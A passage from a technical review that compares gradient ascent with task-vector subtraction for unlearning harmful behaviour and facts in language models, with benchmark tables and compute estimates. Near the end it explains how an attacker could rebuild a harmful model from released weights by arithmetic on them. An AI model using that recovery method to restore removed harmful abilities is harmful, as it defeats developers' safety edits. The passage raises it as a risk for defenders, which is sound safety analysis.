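A retain term protects what its examples cover, but it may not protect other abilities. Jin and colleagues measured utility on questions from the retain set itself, so the near-perfect result on Mistral is little evidence that the model kept its skill at arithmetic, translation or anything else outside TOFU. Normalisation and surgery have the same limitation, since they can detect a conflict only with the retain examples in the current batch.

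Including an ability in the retain set doesn't always preserve it. In Anjarlekar and Pombra's run with gradient difference on all weights, accuracy on key facts fell by 36 points for the invented authors in the retain set, but by only about 9 points for real authors and 4 for general facts. The retained invented authors were the most similar to the forget set. A developer removing harmful chemistry answers should expect the worst damage in ordinary chemistry, even with chemistry in the retain set.

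The fixes also add settings to tune. NPO adds β, and Yao and colleagues' method has three weights to balance. A value that works on one model can fail on another. With c = 0.9, gradient difference removed nearly all the targeted answers from Falcon-1B and GPT-2 XL but left 81% of them in Llama 2 7B. Even with equal weights, it left 95% in Mistral 7B.

Weaker gradient ascent can pass the most obvious test while leaving much of the target in place. On the news articles in *MUSE*, normalised gradient difference cut Llama 2 7B's word-for-word recall of the forgotten articles from 0.56 to 0.04, but its score on questions about their content fell only from 0.76 to 0.46. For a harmful behaviour, that remaining knowledge would be the dangerous part. Gradient difference with equal weights lowered the question score further, to 0.29, but it also cut utility from 0.65 to 0.28, while the normalised version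 kept utility at 0.56.

### Repaired ascent as the opponent for subtraction

Defenders of gradient ascent can fairly object to comparing subtraction with plain ascent. Ilharco and colleagues used a perplexity limit to choose λ, which gave subtraction information about what to preserve that their ascent run never had. A retain term gives ascent the same kind of information, and NPO makes its updates shrink during training, as they do in ordinary fine-tuning. On this view, subtraction should have to outperform well-tuned ascent that uses both NPO and a retain term.

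Results depend on the weight given to the retain loss. When Zhang and colleagues unlearned half of TOFU using NPO and a retain loss of equal weight, forget quality was only about 0.001. Raising the retain weight to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 did the same when they unlearned 90% of TOFU. In another experiment, where they unlearned 10%, raising the weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, and only larger weights made forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts, so the model behaves like a retrained one.

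That last benefit may not apply to harmful behaviour, which has no retrained model to use as a reference. Most of the evidence for NPO and normalised gradient difference concerns facts and memorised text. Anjarlekar and Pombra tested their method on harmful prompts, but they trained the model towards refusals instead of using ascent. Sasaki and colleagues used ascent with a retain term against harmful answers, but the rate of harmful answers to disguised questions was still as high as 42%.

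The defenders' argument also applies to subtraction. The 2024 comparison fixed λ at 1 rather than tuning it, and a developer could use retain data when training the copy that supplies the task vector. A comparison that allows a retain set and several rounds of tuning for ascent should allow them for subtraction too.

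## Can task-vector subtraction be made more complete?

Two faults in a plain task vector limit how much of a behaviour it can remove when subtracted. It covers only the harmful patterns in its training data, so the model may still give other kinds of harmful answers. It also contains general skills, such as following instructions and writing fluent text, so subtracting it weakens those too.

The second fault makes the first one harder to fix, because a larger λ removes more general skill along with more of the unwanted behaviour. If the vector contained less general skill, the developer could subtract more of it before utility fell too far. Several attempts at more complete removal therefore try mainly to reduce the general skill in the vector.

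### Teaching the copy harmful answers to the wrong questions

Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), the extension of subtraction that Liu and colleagues proposed, changes only how the developer trains the copy. Training combines three losses:

- **Guided distortion** is the usual cross-entropy loss on harmful questions with their own harmful answers. On its own, it gives the plain task vector.
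- **Random disassociation** is the same loss on harmful questions with harmful answers to other questions. A question about ruining a neighbour's lawn might come with instructions for robbing a bank.
- **Preservation divergence** uses ordinary questions. It compares the copy's next-token probabilities with the original model's and is meant to drive them apart, so that subtraction reverses the change.

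For the Llama 2 models, the three losses have weights of 2.5, 1 and 0.5. The developer then subtracts the whole task vector (λ = 1). To find out what each loss contributes, Liu and colleagues trained copies without the second loss, the third or both. The perplexity figures are again for answers to ordinary questions.

| Losses used to train the copy | Llama 2 7B: harmful, seen / unseen (%) | Perplexity | Llama 2 13B: harmful, seen / unseen (%) | Perplexity |
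|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided distortion only (plain vector) | 35 / 39 | 72.2 | 37 / 38 | 26.4 |
| With preservation divergence | 28.5 / 32 | 22.9 | 34.5 / 32 | 21.8 |
| With random disassociation | 5.5 / 6 | 30.5 | 8.5 / 11.5 | 26.4 |
| All three (SKU) | 3 / 3.5 | 24.9 | 3 / 4 | 24.3 |

The mismatched answers account for most of the reduction in harm. On OPT-2.7B, they account for all of it on seen questions, where the rate of harmful answers was 3% with or without the third loss, preservation divergence. Preservation divergence mainly improved fluency.

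Liu and colleagues think the mismatched answers help because they expose the copy to more varied harmful content, which would address the first fault. They may also help with the second. A question about lawns doesn't help the copy predict an answer about banks, so training can lower the loss only by making harmful text more likely whatever the question. The vector would then contain more of the tendency to write harmful text and less of the ability to match an answer to a question. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

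SKU may also simply subtract more. The second loss adds more harmful text to every training step, which may produce a longer task vector, and a longer vector has the same effect as a larger λ. This probably doesn't fully explain SKU's results, because subtracting more of the plain vector should raise perplexity on Llama 2 7B above 72.2, whereas SKU lowered it to 24.9.

Training SKU for longer barely reduced its fluency. Between steps 200 and 1,000, its harmful rate on seen questions fell from 44% to 3%, while perplexity on ordinary questions rose only from 23.9 to 24.9. Its replies to harmful questions were also fluent, with a perplexity of about 27, against more than 1,000 for gradient ascent, so its harmful rate isn't low because it produces gibberish.

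The evidence that SKU removes only the unwanted behaviour is weaker. The model treated with SKU answered ordinary questions fluently, but by BLEURT score its answers were further in meaning from the original model's (−1.21) than were those of a model fine-tuned on safe answers (−0.85). Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were correct. They also didn't test jailbreaks, though Sasaki and colleagues later partly filled that gap with an experiment on medical models.

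### Should the copy change on ordinary questions?

The reasoning behind preservation divergence is odd. If the model responds roughly linearly to small changes in its weights, then making the copy drift from the original on ordinary questions makes the subtracted model drift just as far in the opposite direction. If the copy is less fluent, the subtracted model might be more fluent, but it would still differ from the original. The copy should therefore answer ordinary questions as the original does, so that subtraction leaves those answers unchanged.

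The printed formulas may in fact do this. Liu and colleagues define the third loss as the negative of the KL divergence between the original model and the copy:

L_PD = −Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Their training update then adds the gradient of this loss, where it subtracts the gradients of the other two:

θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_GD − ε₂∇L_RD + ε₃∇L_PD

The printed update adds the gradient of the negative KL divergence, which lowers the divergence. It therefore keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary questions, contrary to the description in the text. If the experiments followed the formula, the third loss is an ordinary retain term and its benefit is easy to understand, but the benefit is more surprising if they followed the text.

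A later method keeps the copy close on purpose. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, train a copy to memorise the forget set while penalising any change in its predictions on the retain set. They then compute

θ_new = (1 + α)θ − αθ_mem

where θ_mem is the memorising copy. They call this model extrapolation (MOX) and present it as a replacement for gradient ascent. Rearranging gives θ − α(θ_mem − θ), which is task-vector subtraction with α in place of λ. The new parts are the retain penalty during training, a wider range of strengths, and an optional running average of the unlearned models produced as training proceeds.

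Huang and colleagues tested MOX on the news articles in *MUSE*, using Llama 2 7B. The table shows how well each model reproduces, word for word, the articles to be forgotten, and how well it answers questions about those articles and the ones to be retained.

| Model | Recall of forgotten text | Questions, forgotten | Questions, retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
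| Plain subtraction | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| MOX, α = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| MOX, α = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 |
| MOX, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| MOX, α = 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |

At α = 4, MOX removed nearly all of the target and barely affected retained articles. Its score of 1.6 is far below the retrained model's 33.1, which is too low if the aim is to imitate retraining but would be very good for a harmful behaviour, where lower is better. The result also suggests that the λ range of 0 to 1, which Ilharco and colleagues used for toxic text, is too narrow once the copy has a retain penalty. However, the last column covers only the kind of material that the penalty protects, so it can't show whether the model kept its other abilities.

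The results on TOFU are much less impressive. Forget quality on Llama 2 7B rose from 0.007 with plain subtraction to 0.063 with MOX at α = 4, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But plain subtraction did slightly better on overlap with the correct answers, scoring 0.45 on forgotten authors, where lower is better, and 0.98 on retained ones, compared with 0.47 and 0.97 for MOX. The retain penalty seems to do little on this benchmark. Adding it to MOX lowered overlap on forgotten authors from 0.43 to 0.40 and raised it on retained ones from 0.86 to 0.87.

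Huang and colleagues also compared the memorising copy's weight change with that of a model trained with NPO, the gentler variant of ascent, and found that the two pointed in almost opposite directions. Subtracting the memorising copy's vector therefore moves the weights in nearly the same direction as NPO, which makes the two families of methods seem more similar than their names do. Huang and colleagues also prove that descent converges without collapse, but their proof, like the theorem of Wuerkaixi and colleagues, covers only the copy and not the model left after subtraction.

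### Taking the general part out of the vector

Another approach is to estimate the general part of the vector and remove it. Contrastive weight steering does this with two fine-tuned copies, one trained to behave badly and the other to behave well, and subtracts the difference between them:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ_bad − θ_good)

Suppose one weight controls harmful content and another controls the format of answers. Training on harmful answers changes them by 0.8 and 0.6, and training on harmless answers in the same format changes them by 0 and 0.6. The difference is (0.8, 0), so subtracting it doesn't change the format. If the developer stops the harmless training too early and gets (0, 0.3), the difference is (0.8, 0.3), and subtracting it still removes half of the format change.

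Projection avoids this dependence on length. The developer removes from the bad vector whatever lies along the direction of the good one:

τ′ = τ_bad − (τ_bad·τ_good / ‖τ_good‖²)τ_good

With (0, 0.3) as the good vector, this gives (0.8, 0) again. The example is easy for both methods because each weight affects only one behaviour or skill. In a real model, the good vector also contains whatever is specific to the good examples, and neither formula can separate that from general skill.

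The contrastive formula can be rewritten as θ − λτ_bad + λτ_good, so it adds good behaviour as well as subtracting bad behaviour. If the good copy learned to refuse dangerous requests, some or most of the improvement could come from the added refusals. A convincing test would need to include the original model with only λτ_good added. The method also needs examples of good behaviour, and developers often choose subtraction to avoid needing them.

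Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, correct the vector without a second copy. They looked at the 30 weights that subtraction would raise most in a TOFU experiment, and found that for most of them the change would also raise the loss on the retain set. Their method, PerTA, therefore multiplies each entry of the task vector by its own coefficient:

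w = |g_F| / (|g_F| + |g_R|)

Here g_F and g_R are the gradients of the forget and retain losses for that weight. If g_F is three times as large as g_R, subtraction removes 75% of the entry. A second version squares both gradients, which raises the share removed to 90%. Anjarlekar and Pombra used a similar ratio to choose which weights to train with gradient ascent.

When the two gradients are equal, w is 0.5 in both versions, so much of what PerTA does may be halving the vector. Cai and colleagues tested this by unlearning 10% of TOFU from Llama 3.2 1B. Forget quality is on a logarithmic scale, where the usual threshold of 0.05 is about −1.3. Extraction strength is roughly the share of an answer that the model can complete from its opening words.

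| Model | Forget quality (log₁₀) | Utility | Extraction, forgotten | Extraction, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −21.4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Whole vector | −12.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Half of the vector | −2.8 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| PerTA | −1.1 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| PerTA, squared gradients | −1.7 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Subtracting half the vector gave about 86% of PerTA's improvement in forget quality and preserved slightly more of the answers the model was meant to keep. Only the first version of PerTA passed the threshold, so the individual coefficients add something. They also save the developer from searching for the best constant to scale the vector by, which varies. When the forget set was only 1% of the authors, subtracting half the vector gave worse forget quality than subtracting all of it, while PerTA gave better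 forget quality.

Subtracting even the best of these vectors removed more than half of the original model's extraction strength on retained authors. PerTA preserved far more on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring 0.88 when unlearning 5% of the authors, compared with 0.99 for the original model. But the unlearning was less complete. Forget quality was only −4.5, and extraction strength on forgotten authors was 0.16, compared with 0.07 for the retrained model.

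PerTA does not solve the problem of shared skills either. A weight that matters equally for explaining a poison and explaining a recipe gets a coefficient of 0.5, so subtraction still removes half of its task-vector entry. TOFU and MUSE test the removal of facts and text, where forgotten and retained material differ in names and details. Harmful and harmless answers would probably share more of the important weights.

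### Changing fewer weights

Subtraction can also do less damage if the task vector leaves most of the model alone. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, start from the linear condition for harmless subtraction described earlier, τ·∇f(x; θ) = 0 for inputs outside the forget domain. Enforcing this directly would require data from every other task. Their method, TaLoS, instead trains only weights for which the gradient is already close to zero. It works in three steps:

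1. For each weight, average the squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities over the forget data. A low score means that small changes to the weight barely affect the output.
2. Freeze the weights with high scores, which in practice means 90% to 99% of the model.
3. Fine-tune the rest on the forget set and subtract the result as usual.

TaLoS needs no retain data for steps 1 to 3, because the least sensitive weights were much the same for every task. Iurada and colleagues used one task to identify the least sensitive 10% of weights, deleted them, and found that accuracy on the other tasks did not fall much. A retain or control set is still useful for choosing λ.

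They then subtracted each task from CLIP and from T5, an older family of language models. For each method, they report the lowest accuracy it reached on the unwanted task while keeping at least 95% of the accuracy on a control task.

| Model | Original, unwanted task (%) | Plain vector (%) | TaLoS (%) | Control task: original / plain / TaLoS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.7 | 24.0 | 11.0 | 63.3 / 60.4 / 60.7 |
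| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 65.5 | 20.6 | 10.7 | 75.5 / 72.7 / 73.6 |
| T5-Small | 55.7 | 43.1 | 39.6 | 45.7 / 45.5 / 45.7 |
| T5-Large | 51.7 | 41.5 | 37.2 | 45.7 / 45.5 / 45.7 |

TaLoS halved the remaining accuracy on images but improved on the plain vector by only about four points on T5. Iurada and colleagues conclude that subtracting language tasks without affecting the control task is inherently harder. But T5-Large stayed above 45% on the control task with every method, although keeping 95% of its original accuracy would have allowed it to fall to 43.4%. Damage to the control task therefore rarely limited the subtraction. Instead, either λ reached the top of its range or a larger λ no longer lowered accuracy on the unwanted task. In both cases, a cleaner vector alone would not have made the removal more complete.

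The same experiments lend some support to the suspicion that low-rank adapters are too limited for this work. Subtracting a linearised adapter on two of the attention matrices left accuracy on the unwanted tasks at 48.4% for T5-Large and 55.3% for T5-Small, where it removed almost nothing. But SKU worked well with Liu and colleagues' adapters for Llama 2, which were not linearised.

TaLoS freezes the weights on which the original ability depends most, so subtraction must counteract the ability through other weights. Whatever produced the ability may still be in the model, and measuring accuracy can't show whether it is.

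### Keeping the changes on which several copies agree

*NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2024) selects weights after training. A developer looking for good settings usually fine-tunes many copies of a model and discards all but one. NegMerge uses all of them, typically 10 to 30. It averages their task vectors but sets an entry to zero unless that weight changed in the same direction in every copy. For example, changes of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 in three copies give a merged entry of 0.033, while changes of 0.04, −0.01 and 0.03 give zero.

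With 30 fine-tuned copies, 7% to 10% of the task-vector entries had the same sign in every copy and were kept. Thirty random signs would all agree about twice in a billion tries, so the agreement isn't due to chance. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that these entries come from the forget set and the others from the settings of individual runs.

Their tests on CLIP partly support this. The original model's accuracy on a dataset of car photographs was 59.6%. Subtracting only the agreed entries lowered it to 27.4%, compared with 31.7% for the plain average and 40.2% for only the disputed entries, all with about 60% accuracy on ImageNet. The disputed entries therefore clearly contained some knowledge of cars too. Adding the merged vector instead of subtracting it gave a model about as accurate on cars as the best single copy (87.1% compared with 86.6%), with much less damage to its ImageNet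 accuracy (61.7% compared with 52.7%).

NegMerge improved forgetting modestly. Averaged over eight tasks on the smallest CLIP model, accuracy fell from 48.1% to 20.8% with NegMerge and to 23.6% with the best single vector. Averaging all the vectors gave 22.5%, so more than a third of the improvement came from using many vectors and the rest from dropping entries whose signs differed between vectors.

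Kim and colleagues expect NegMerge to extend to language models, but agreement between copies doesn't separate bad behaviour from general skill. Thirty copies trained on fluent harmful answers would agree on fluency as much as on harm. NegMerge should therefore reduce the noise in the vector but leave its overlap with useful abilities mostly intact. It might work better if the copies were trained on different data as well as with different settings, for example on harmful answers in different formats and styles.

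### How good was the plain vector?

All these gains depend on the plain task vector used as the baseline, and its results vary widely between papers. Two of the papers report opposite failures for it on the *MUSE* news articles, even though both used the same Llama 2 7B model.

| Source | Questions on forgotten articles, before → after | Questions on retained articles, before → after |
|---|---|---|
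| Huang and colleagues | 63.9 → 66.2 | 55.2 → 55.8 |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.4 → 1.1 | 55.5 → 2.3 |

Subtraction removed nothing in the first case and destroyed nearly everything in the second, possibly because of the training settings. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their copy at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate Huang and colleagues report, and started from a version of the model that had not yet learned any of the articles. A stronger setting would probably have helped the first baseline and a smaller λ the second, so neither comparison shows how well a plain vector works when it is properly tuned.

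Kim and colleagues measured the effect of tuning directly and found that accuracy on an unwanted image task after subtraction varied by up to 15 percentage points across fine-tuning settings. This is several times NegMerge's advantage over the best single vector, and larger than the gain from TaLoS on either T5 model in the table. SKU's reduction in harmful answers on Llama 2 7B, from 35% to 3%, is harder to attribute to tuning, because SKU also improved fluency. It is also the only one of these large gains measured on harmful answers.

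## What does each method cost?

A single run of plain gradient ascent takes about as much computation as the fine-tuning that produces a task vector. The methods differ more in how developers tune them and what developers can do with the result. Subtraction also requires creating a deliberately harmful copy of the model.

### Counting the operations

In a forward pass, the model computes its predictions, and each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing the gradient takes roughly twice as many operations again. This gives the standard estimates:

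forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 7 billion weights for five passes through a forget set of 1 million tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations. An Nvidia A100, which several of these studies used, can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that peak, the run takes about 28 minutes. The estimate is the same for gradient ascent and fine-tuning because reversing the sign of the gradient adds no computation.

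The subtraction itself takes three operations per weight, or 2.1 × 10¹⁰ in total, which is a ten-millionth of the number used in the training. Loading the two models from disk takes longer than the arithmetic.

Retain terms require much more compute. With a retain set as large as the forget set, the developer trains on another 5 million tokens. A divergence penalty also requires an extra forward pass to get the original model's predictions on those tokens. The table uses the same counting rules for several methods from earlier sections.

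| Method | Operations (× 10¹⁷) | Minutes on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 2.1 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning for a plain task vector | 2.1 | 28 |
| NPO without a retain term | 2.8 | 37 |
| Ascent with an ordinary retain loss | 4.2 | 56 |
| Ascent with a divergence penalty | 4.9 | 65 |
| Fine-tuning for a task vector, with a divergence penalty | 4.9 | 65 |
| Ascent with a divergence penalty and mismatched answers | 7.0 | 93 |
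| SKU | 7.0 | 93 |

The last two rows assume one mismatched answer per prompt, the same length as the real one. A repair takes about the same computation whichever method it is applied to, so comparing plain subtraction with ascent plus a retain term gives ascent more than twice the computation. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) corrects for this kind of imbalance by allowing ten epochs for methods that use only the forget set and five for methods that also use a retain set of the same size.

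NPO compares each answer's current probability with its original probability, which never changes. The developer can therefore compute the original probabilities once and store one number per answer, which adds about 7% to the computation required for plain ascent instead of 33%. A divergence penalty needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. For 1 million retain tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, storing these probabilities takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so recomputing them may be easier.

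NegMerge takes the most compute of the repairs to subtraction. Fine-tuning thirty copies of the model would take about 14 hours in this example, but a developer who had already made them while searching for good settings would need no extra time.

### Memory

Both methods need the same memory for training. In a common set-up, each trainable weight takes up 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. For 7 billion weights that is 112 gigabytes, before counting the model's intermediate results. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes, so full training at this precision needs at least two. The 28 minutes is therefore a measure of total work, since the run would not fit on one chip. Liu and colleagues used three 80-gigabyte A100s for OPT-2.7B and four for the Llama 2 models.

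A frozen reference copy for NPO or a divergence penalty adds 14 gigabytes. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) describes keeping the copy in the computer's main memory and moving it to the graphics chip only when it is needed for training. This saves space on the chip, but the transfers take time.

Adapters reduce all of these requirements. An adapter for a 7-billion-weight model might have 20 million trainable weights, which need about 0.3 gigabytes for training. The original model still takes up 14 gigabytes, but it needs no gradients or running averages. Skipping the gradients for the frozen weights also cuts the computation by about a third, so the example takes roughly 19 minutes. The developer doesn't need a reference copy, because switching the adapter off gives the original model.

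Using an adapter saves the same amount during training with either method, but with subtraction it also saves storage. A full task vector takes up 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, while an adapter of this size takes up about 40 megabytes.

### Measured times

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that direct preference optimization, the method NPO derives from, took up to 40 minutes per unlearning task on one A100. The paper notes that the reference model slows down both methods. The reported times exclude building the forget set, which the paper describes as a complex procedure. For a behaviour such as answering dangerous questions, collecting and checking good examples could easily take longer than the training.

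Testing takes time too. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), each unlearning run and its evaluation took four to eight hours on two workstation graphics cards. The unlearning and attack tests in *The Geometry of Ignorance* took 10 to 20 minutes per run. The studies used different models, data and tests, so their times are weak evidence of which method is faster. None of them gives a separate time for task-vector subtraction.

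### Two per cent of the time of reinforcement learning

The best-known claim about computing time comes from Yao and colleagues, who report that unlearning gave better alignment than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in about 2% of the time. They measured both on OPT-1.3B with a single A100. The RLHF time covers three stages: fine-tuning on good answers, training a reward model to rate answers, and using its ratings to train the language model further. The unlearning run used 1,000 batches of two examples each.

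"Better alignment" here means a lower rate of harmful replies. The table shows results on harmful prompts not used in unlearning, and the quality of answers to ordinary questions as rated by a separate reward model.

| OPT-1.3B | Harmful replies (%) | Diversity of those replies | Quality on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53 | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| Fine-tuned on good answers only | 38 | 0.81 | −2.92 |
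| Full RLHF | 7.5 | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| Ascent with divergence penalty | 3 | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| Same, plus mismatched answers | 7 | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| Same, plus a fixed refusal | 3 | 0.82 | −3.26 |

Ascent with only the penalty has a lower harmful rate than RLHF, but its replies are mostly whitespace and its ordinary answers are worse. With mismatched answers, the harmful rate is about the same as with RLHF. The best evidence for the claim is the last row, where Yao and colleagues replaced the mismatched answers with "I can't assist it." and got few harmful replies without an obvious loss of quality. With 200 test prompts, though, the gap between 3% and 7.5% is nine replies.

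The 2% figure leaves out some of the work each method requires. RLHF also needs good answers, which people often have to write, so the full saving could be larger. But the time for unlearning covers only one run, with settings already chosen. Across three models and two versions of the method, the weight on the ascent term ranged from 0.05 to 2 and the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0002. Finding these settings probably took several runs, whereas Yao and colleagues left most of the RLHF settings at their defaults.

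The comparison with RLHF isn't evidence for ascent over subtraction. Yao and colleagues say their ascent method takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, which subtraction also requires. Plain subtraction would therefore have had much the same time advantage over RLHF, whatever its effect on the harmful replies.

### Tuning

Changing λ requires a new test but no new training. Suppose the developer tests each model on 1,000 questions, with 300 tokens for each question and its answer. Each test takes 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 2% of the operations in a training run. It takes more than 2% of the training time, because a model generates its answers one token at a time, which uses the chip less efficiently than training does.

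Changing the learning rate of gradient ascent requires a new run. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes ascent's sensitivity to this setting as well documented. A developer who saves the model at ten points during each run can test ten stopping points without further training, but each saved model takes up 14 gigabytes.

The training settings for the task vector also need tuning, which is easy to overlook. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* lists the learning rate and the number of steps as the settings to tune for ascent. Subtraction requires tuning λ, as well as the learning rate and number of epochs for the fine-tuned copy. The table compares three searches in the 7-billion-weight example.

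| Search | Training runs | Tests | Operations (× 10¹⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction: one copy, ten values of λ | 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Ascent: five learning rates, ten stopping points each | 5 | 50 | 12.6 |
| Subtraction: five learning rates, ten values of λ each | 5 | 50 | 12.6 |

Subtraction takes a fifth as much compute as gradient ascent only if the first fine-tuned copy is good enough. A first fine-tuning run is more likely to succeed than a first ascent run, because ordinary fine-tuning has familiar default settings and its loss levels off. But the fine-tuning settings made a large difference in Kim and colleagues' image experiments, so a developer who doesn't tune them risks a much weaker result.

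Ascent can also have an adjustable strength after training. The developer stores the difference between the ascent-trained model and the original, then adds back only a fraction α of it:

θ_new = θ + α(θ_ascent − θ)

With α = 0.3, the model moves 30% of the way to the end of the run. One ascent run can then be tested at as many strengths as one task vector, with the same compute per test. Ilharco and colleagues got good results from this on image models. It is less clear whether it can rescue a collapsed language model, because the direction of the stored change includes whatever happened during the collapse.

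Setting the learning rate automatically also reduces the number of runs needed. Under the counting rules above, the extra loss measurements in Jin and colleagues' scheduler add about 3% to the compute for a run with forget and retain sets of equal size, far less than repeating the run with another learning rate.

Subtraction can sometimes work with a shorter fine-tuning run. When Ilharco and colleagues added task vectors from two image tasks, accuracy stopped improving after the first few hundred of 2,000 fine-tuning steps. If one pass instead of five were enough for a language model, fine-tuning in the example would take less than six minutes. But removing harmful answers can require a longer run, as Liu and colleagues' results on Llama 2 7B showed.

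### Undoing an edit and using it again

The simplest way to undo either method is to keep a copy of the original weights and restore it. If the developer has since trained the unlearned model on something else, this would also lose the later training. The developer can instead add λτ back to the current weights, or add back the weight difference from gradient ascent, if it was stored. This restores the original weights exactly, apart from rounding, only if nothing else has changed them.

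Several stored vectors allow more choices. If one vector represents insults and another dangerous instructions, the developer can compute

θ_new = θ − λ₁τ₁ − λ₂τ₂

and later change λ₁ without retraining either vector. The vectors may still interfere with each other, so every combination needs its own test. Ilharco and colleagues found little interference when they added pairs of image-task vectors, which kept 98.9% of the accuracy of separate fine-tuned models. With all eight vectors, the figure was 91.2%. Those experiments added abilities, however, and two unwanted behaviours in a language model would probably overlap more than two image tasks.

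Reuse may even remove the need for training data. Ilharco and colleagues made some of their ability-adding vectors from models that other people had fine-tuned and published. A developer could subtract a vector made from a published toxic model without collecting any toxic text. The model being edited must have the same architecture as the model that supplied the vector, and in their experiments both also started from the same pre-trained weights. A new generation of a model would therefore normally need new vectors.

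These savings shrink when requests arrive one after another. In Wuerkaixi and colleagues' procedure, each request starts with a new copy of the current model, so ten requests need ten rounds of fine-tuning. The right strength can also change between rounds. When they unlearned five parts of TOFU in sequence with NPO and a retain term, the model had partly forgotten the later parts before it was trained to unlearn them, so unlearning those parts at the original strength did more damage than necessary. The same problem could affect λ, so the developer may need to choose it again for each request.

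### The deliberately harmful copy

Both methods need harmful examples, but only subtraction involves training a model to imitate them. For example, Ilharco and colleagues' fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 Large wrote toxic text more than half the time. If such a copy leaks, anyone can use it without further training.

The added danger depends on the model. Llama 2 7B already gave harmful answers to more than half of the dangerous questions, so a copy that answers more of them adds limited danger. The increase would be larger for a safety-trained model that normally refuses, especially if the forget set contains expert knowledge that the original model lacks.

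Deleting the copy doesn't remove the risk if the developer keeps the task vector, since adding the vector to the original weights recreates the copy. Storing the vector as an adapter increases the risk, because a 40-megabyte file is easy to steal or share. But the developer needs the vector to adjust the edit later or reuse it, so deleting the vector as well would sacrifice some of subtraction's main conveniences.

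Publishing the unlearned model can also reveal the vector. Suppose the original weights θ are already public and the developer releases θ_new = θ − τ. Anyone can then compute

2θ − θ_new = θ + τ = θ_ft

which is the harmful copy. If the developer used another λ, an attacker could try several multiples of the difference. An attacker who already has harmful examples could train such a copy directly in under half an hour, so the leak matters most when the examples are rare or secret.

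Ascent avoids building this copy, but publishing a model both before and after ascent may carry a similar risk. After one step, the difference between their weights is exactly a task vector with its sign reversed, so subtracting it from the original model strengthens the unwanted behaviour. After a long run, the difference and the reversed task vector diverge, so subtracting the difference is less likely to give a working harmful model.

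## Does the comparison hold for facts and memorised text?

Researchers have compared gradient ascent with task-vector subtraction more often on facts and memorised text than on harmful behaviour. Plain ascent can wreck a model here too. But which method is better varies between tests, and seems to depend on how the researchers set up subtraction and how much they tried to make the model forget.

### News articles and Harry Potter

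*MUSE*, the 2024 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, has two parts. In News, a model must forget 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles and keep 1.6 million tokens of other articles. In Books, it must forget the Harry Potter novels and keep pages about them from a fan wiki. For each part, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on all the material, then tried to remove what it was meant to forget. They used Llama 2 for News and ICLM for Books because neither had seen the relevant text before fine-tuning.

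"MUSE: Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation for Language Models" uses six criteria to evaluate a model after unlearning. The owner of the text wants a model that can't recite it, can't answer questions about it and doesn't reveal that it was in the training data. The company running the model wants it to stay useful, even after large requests to remove text and after several in a row.

The table covers the first two criteria and utility. Recall compares the model's continuation of a forgotten passage with the real one, and the other columns compare its answers with the correct ones. All scores run from 0 to 100.

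| Method | News: recall | News: questions, forgotten | News: questions, retained | Books: recall | Books: questions, forgotten | Books: questions, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Plain ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ascent, retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
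| Ascent, divergence penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO, divergence penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Plain subtraction | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |

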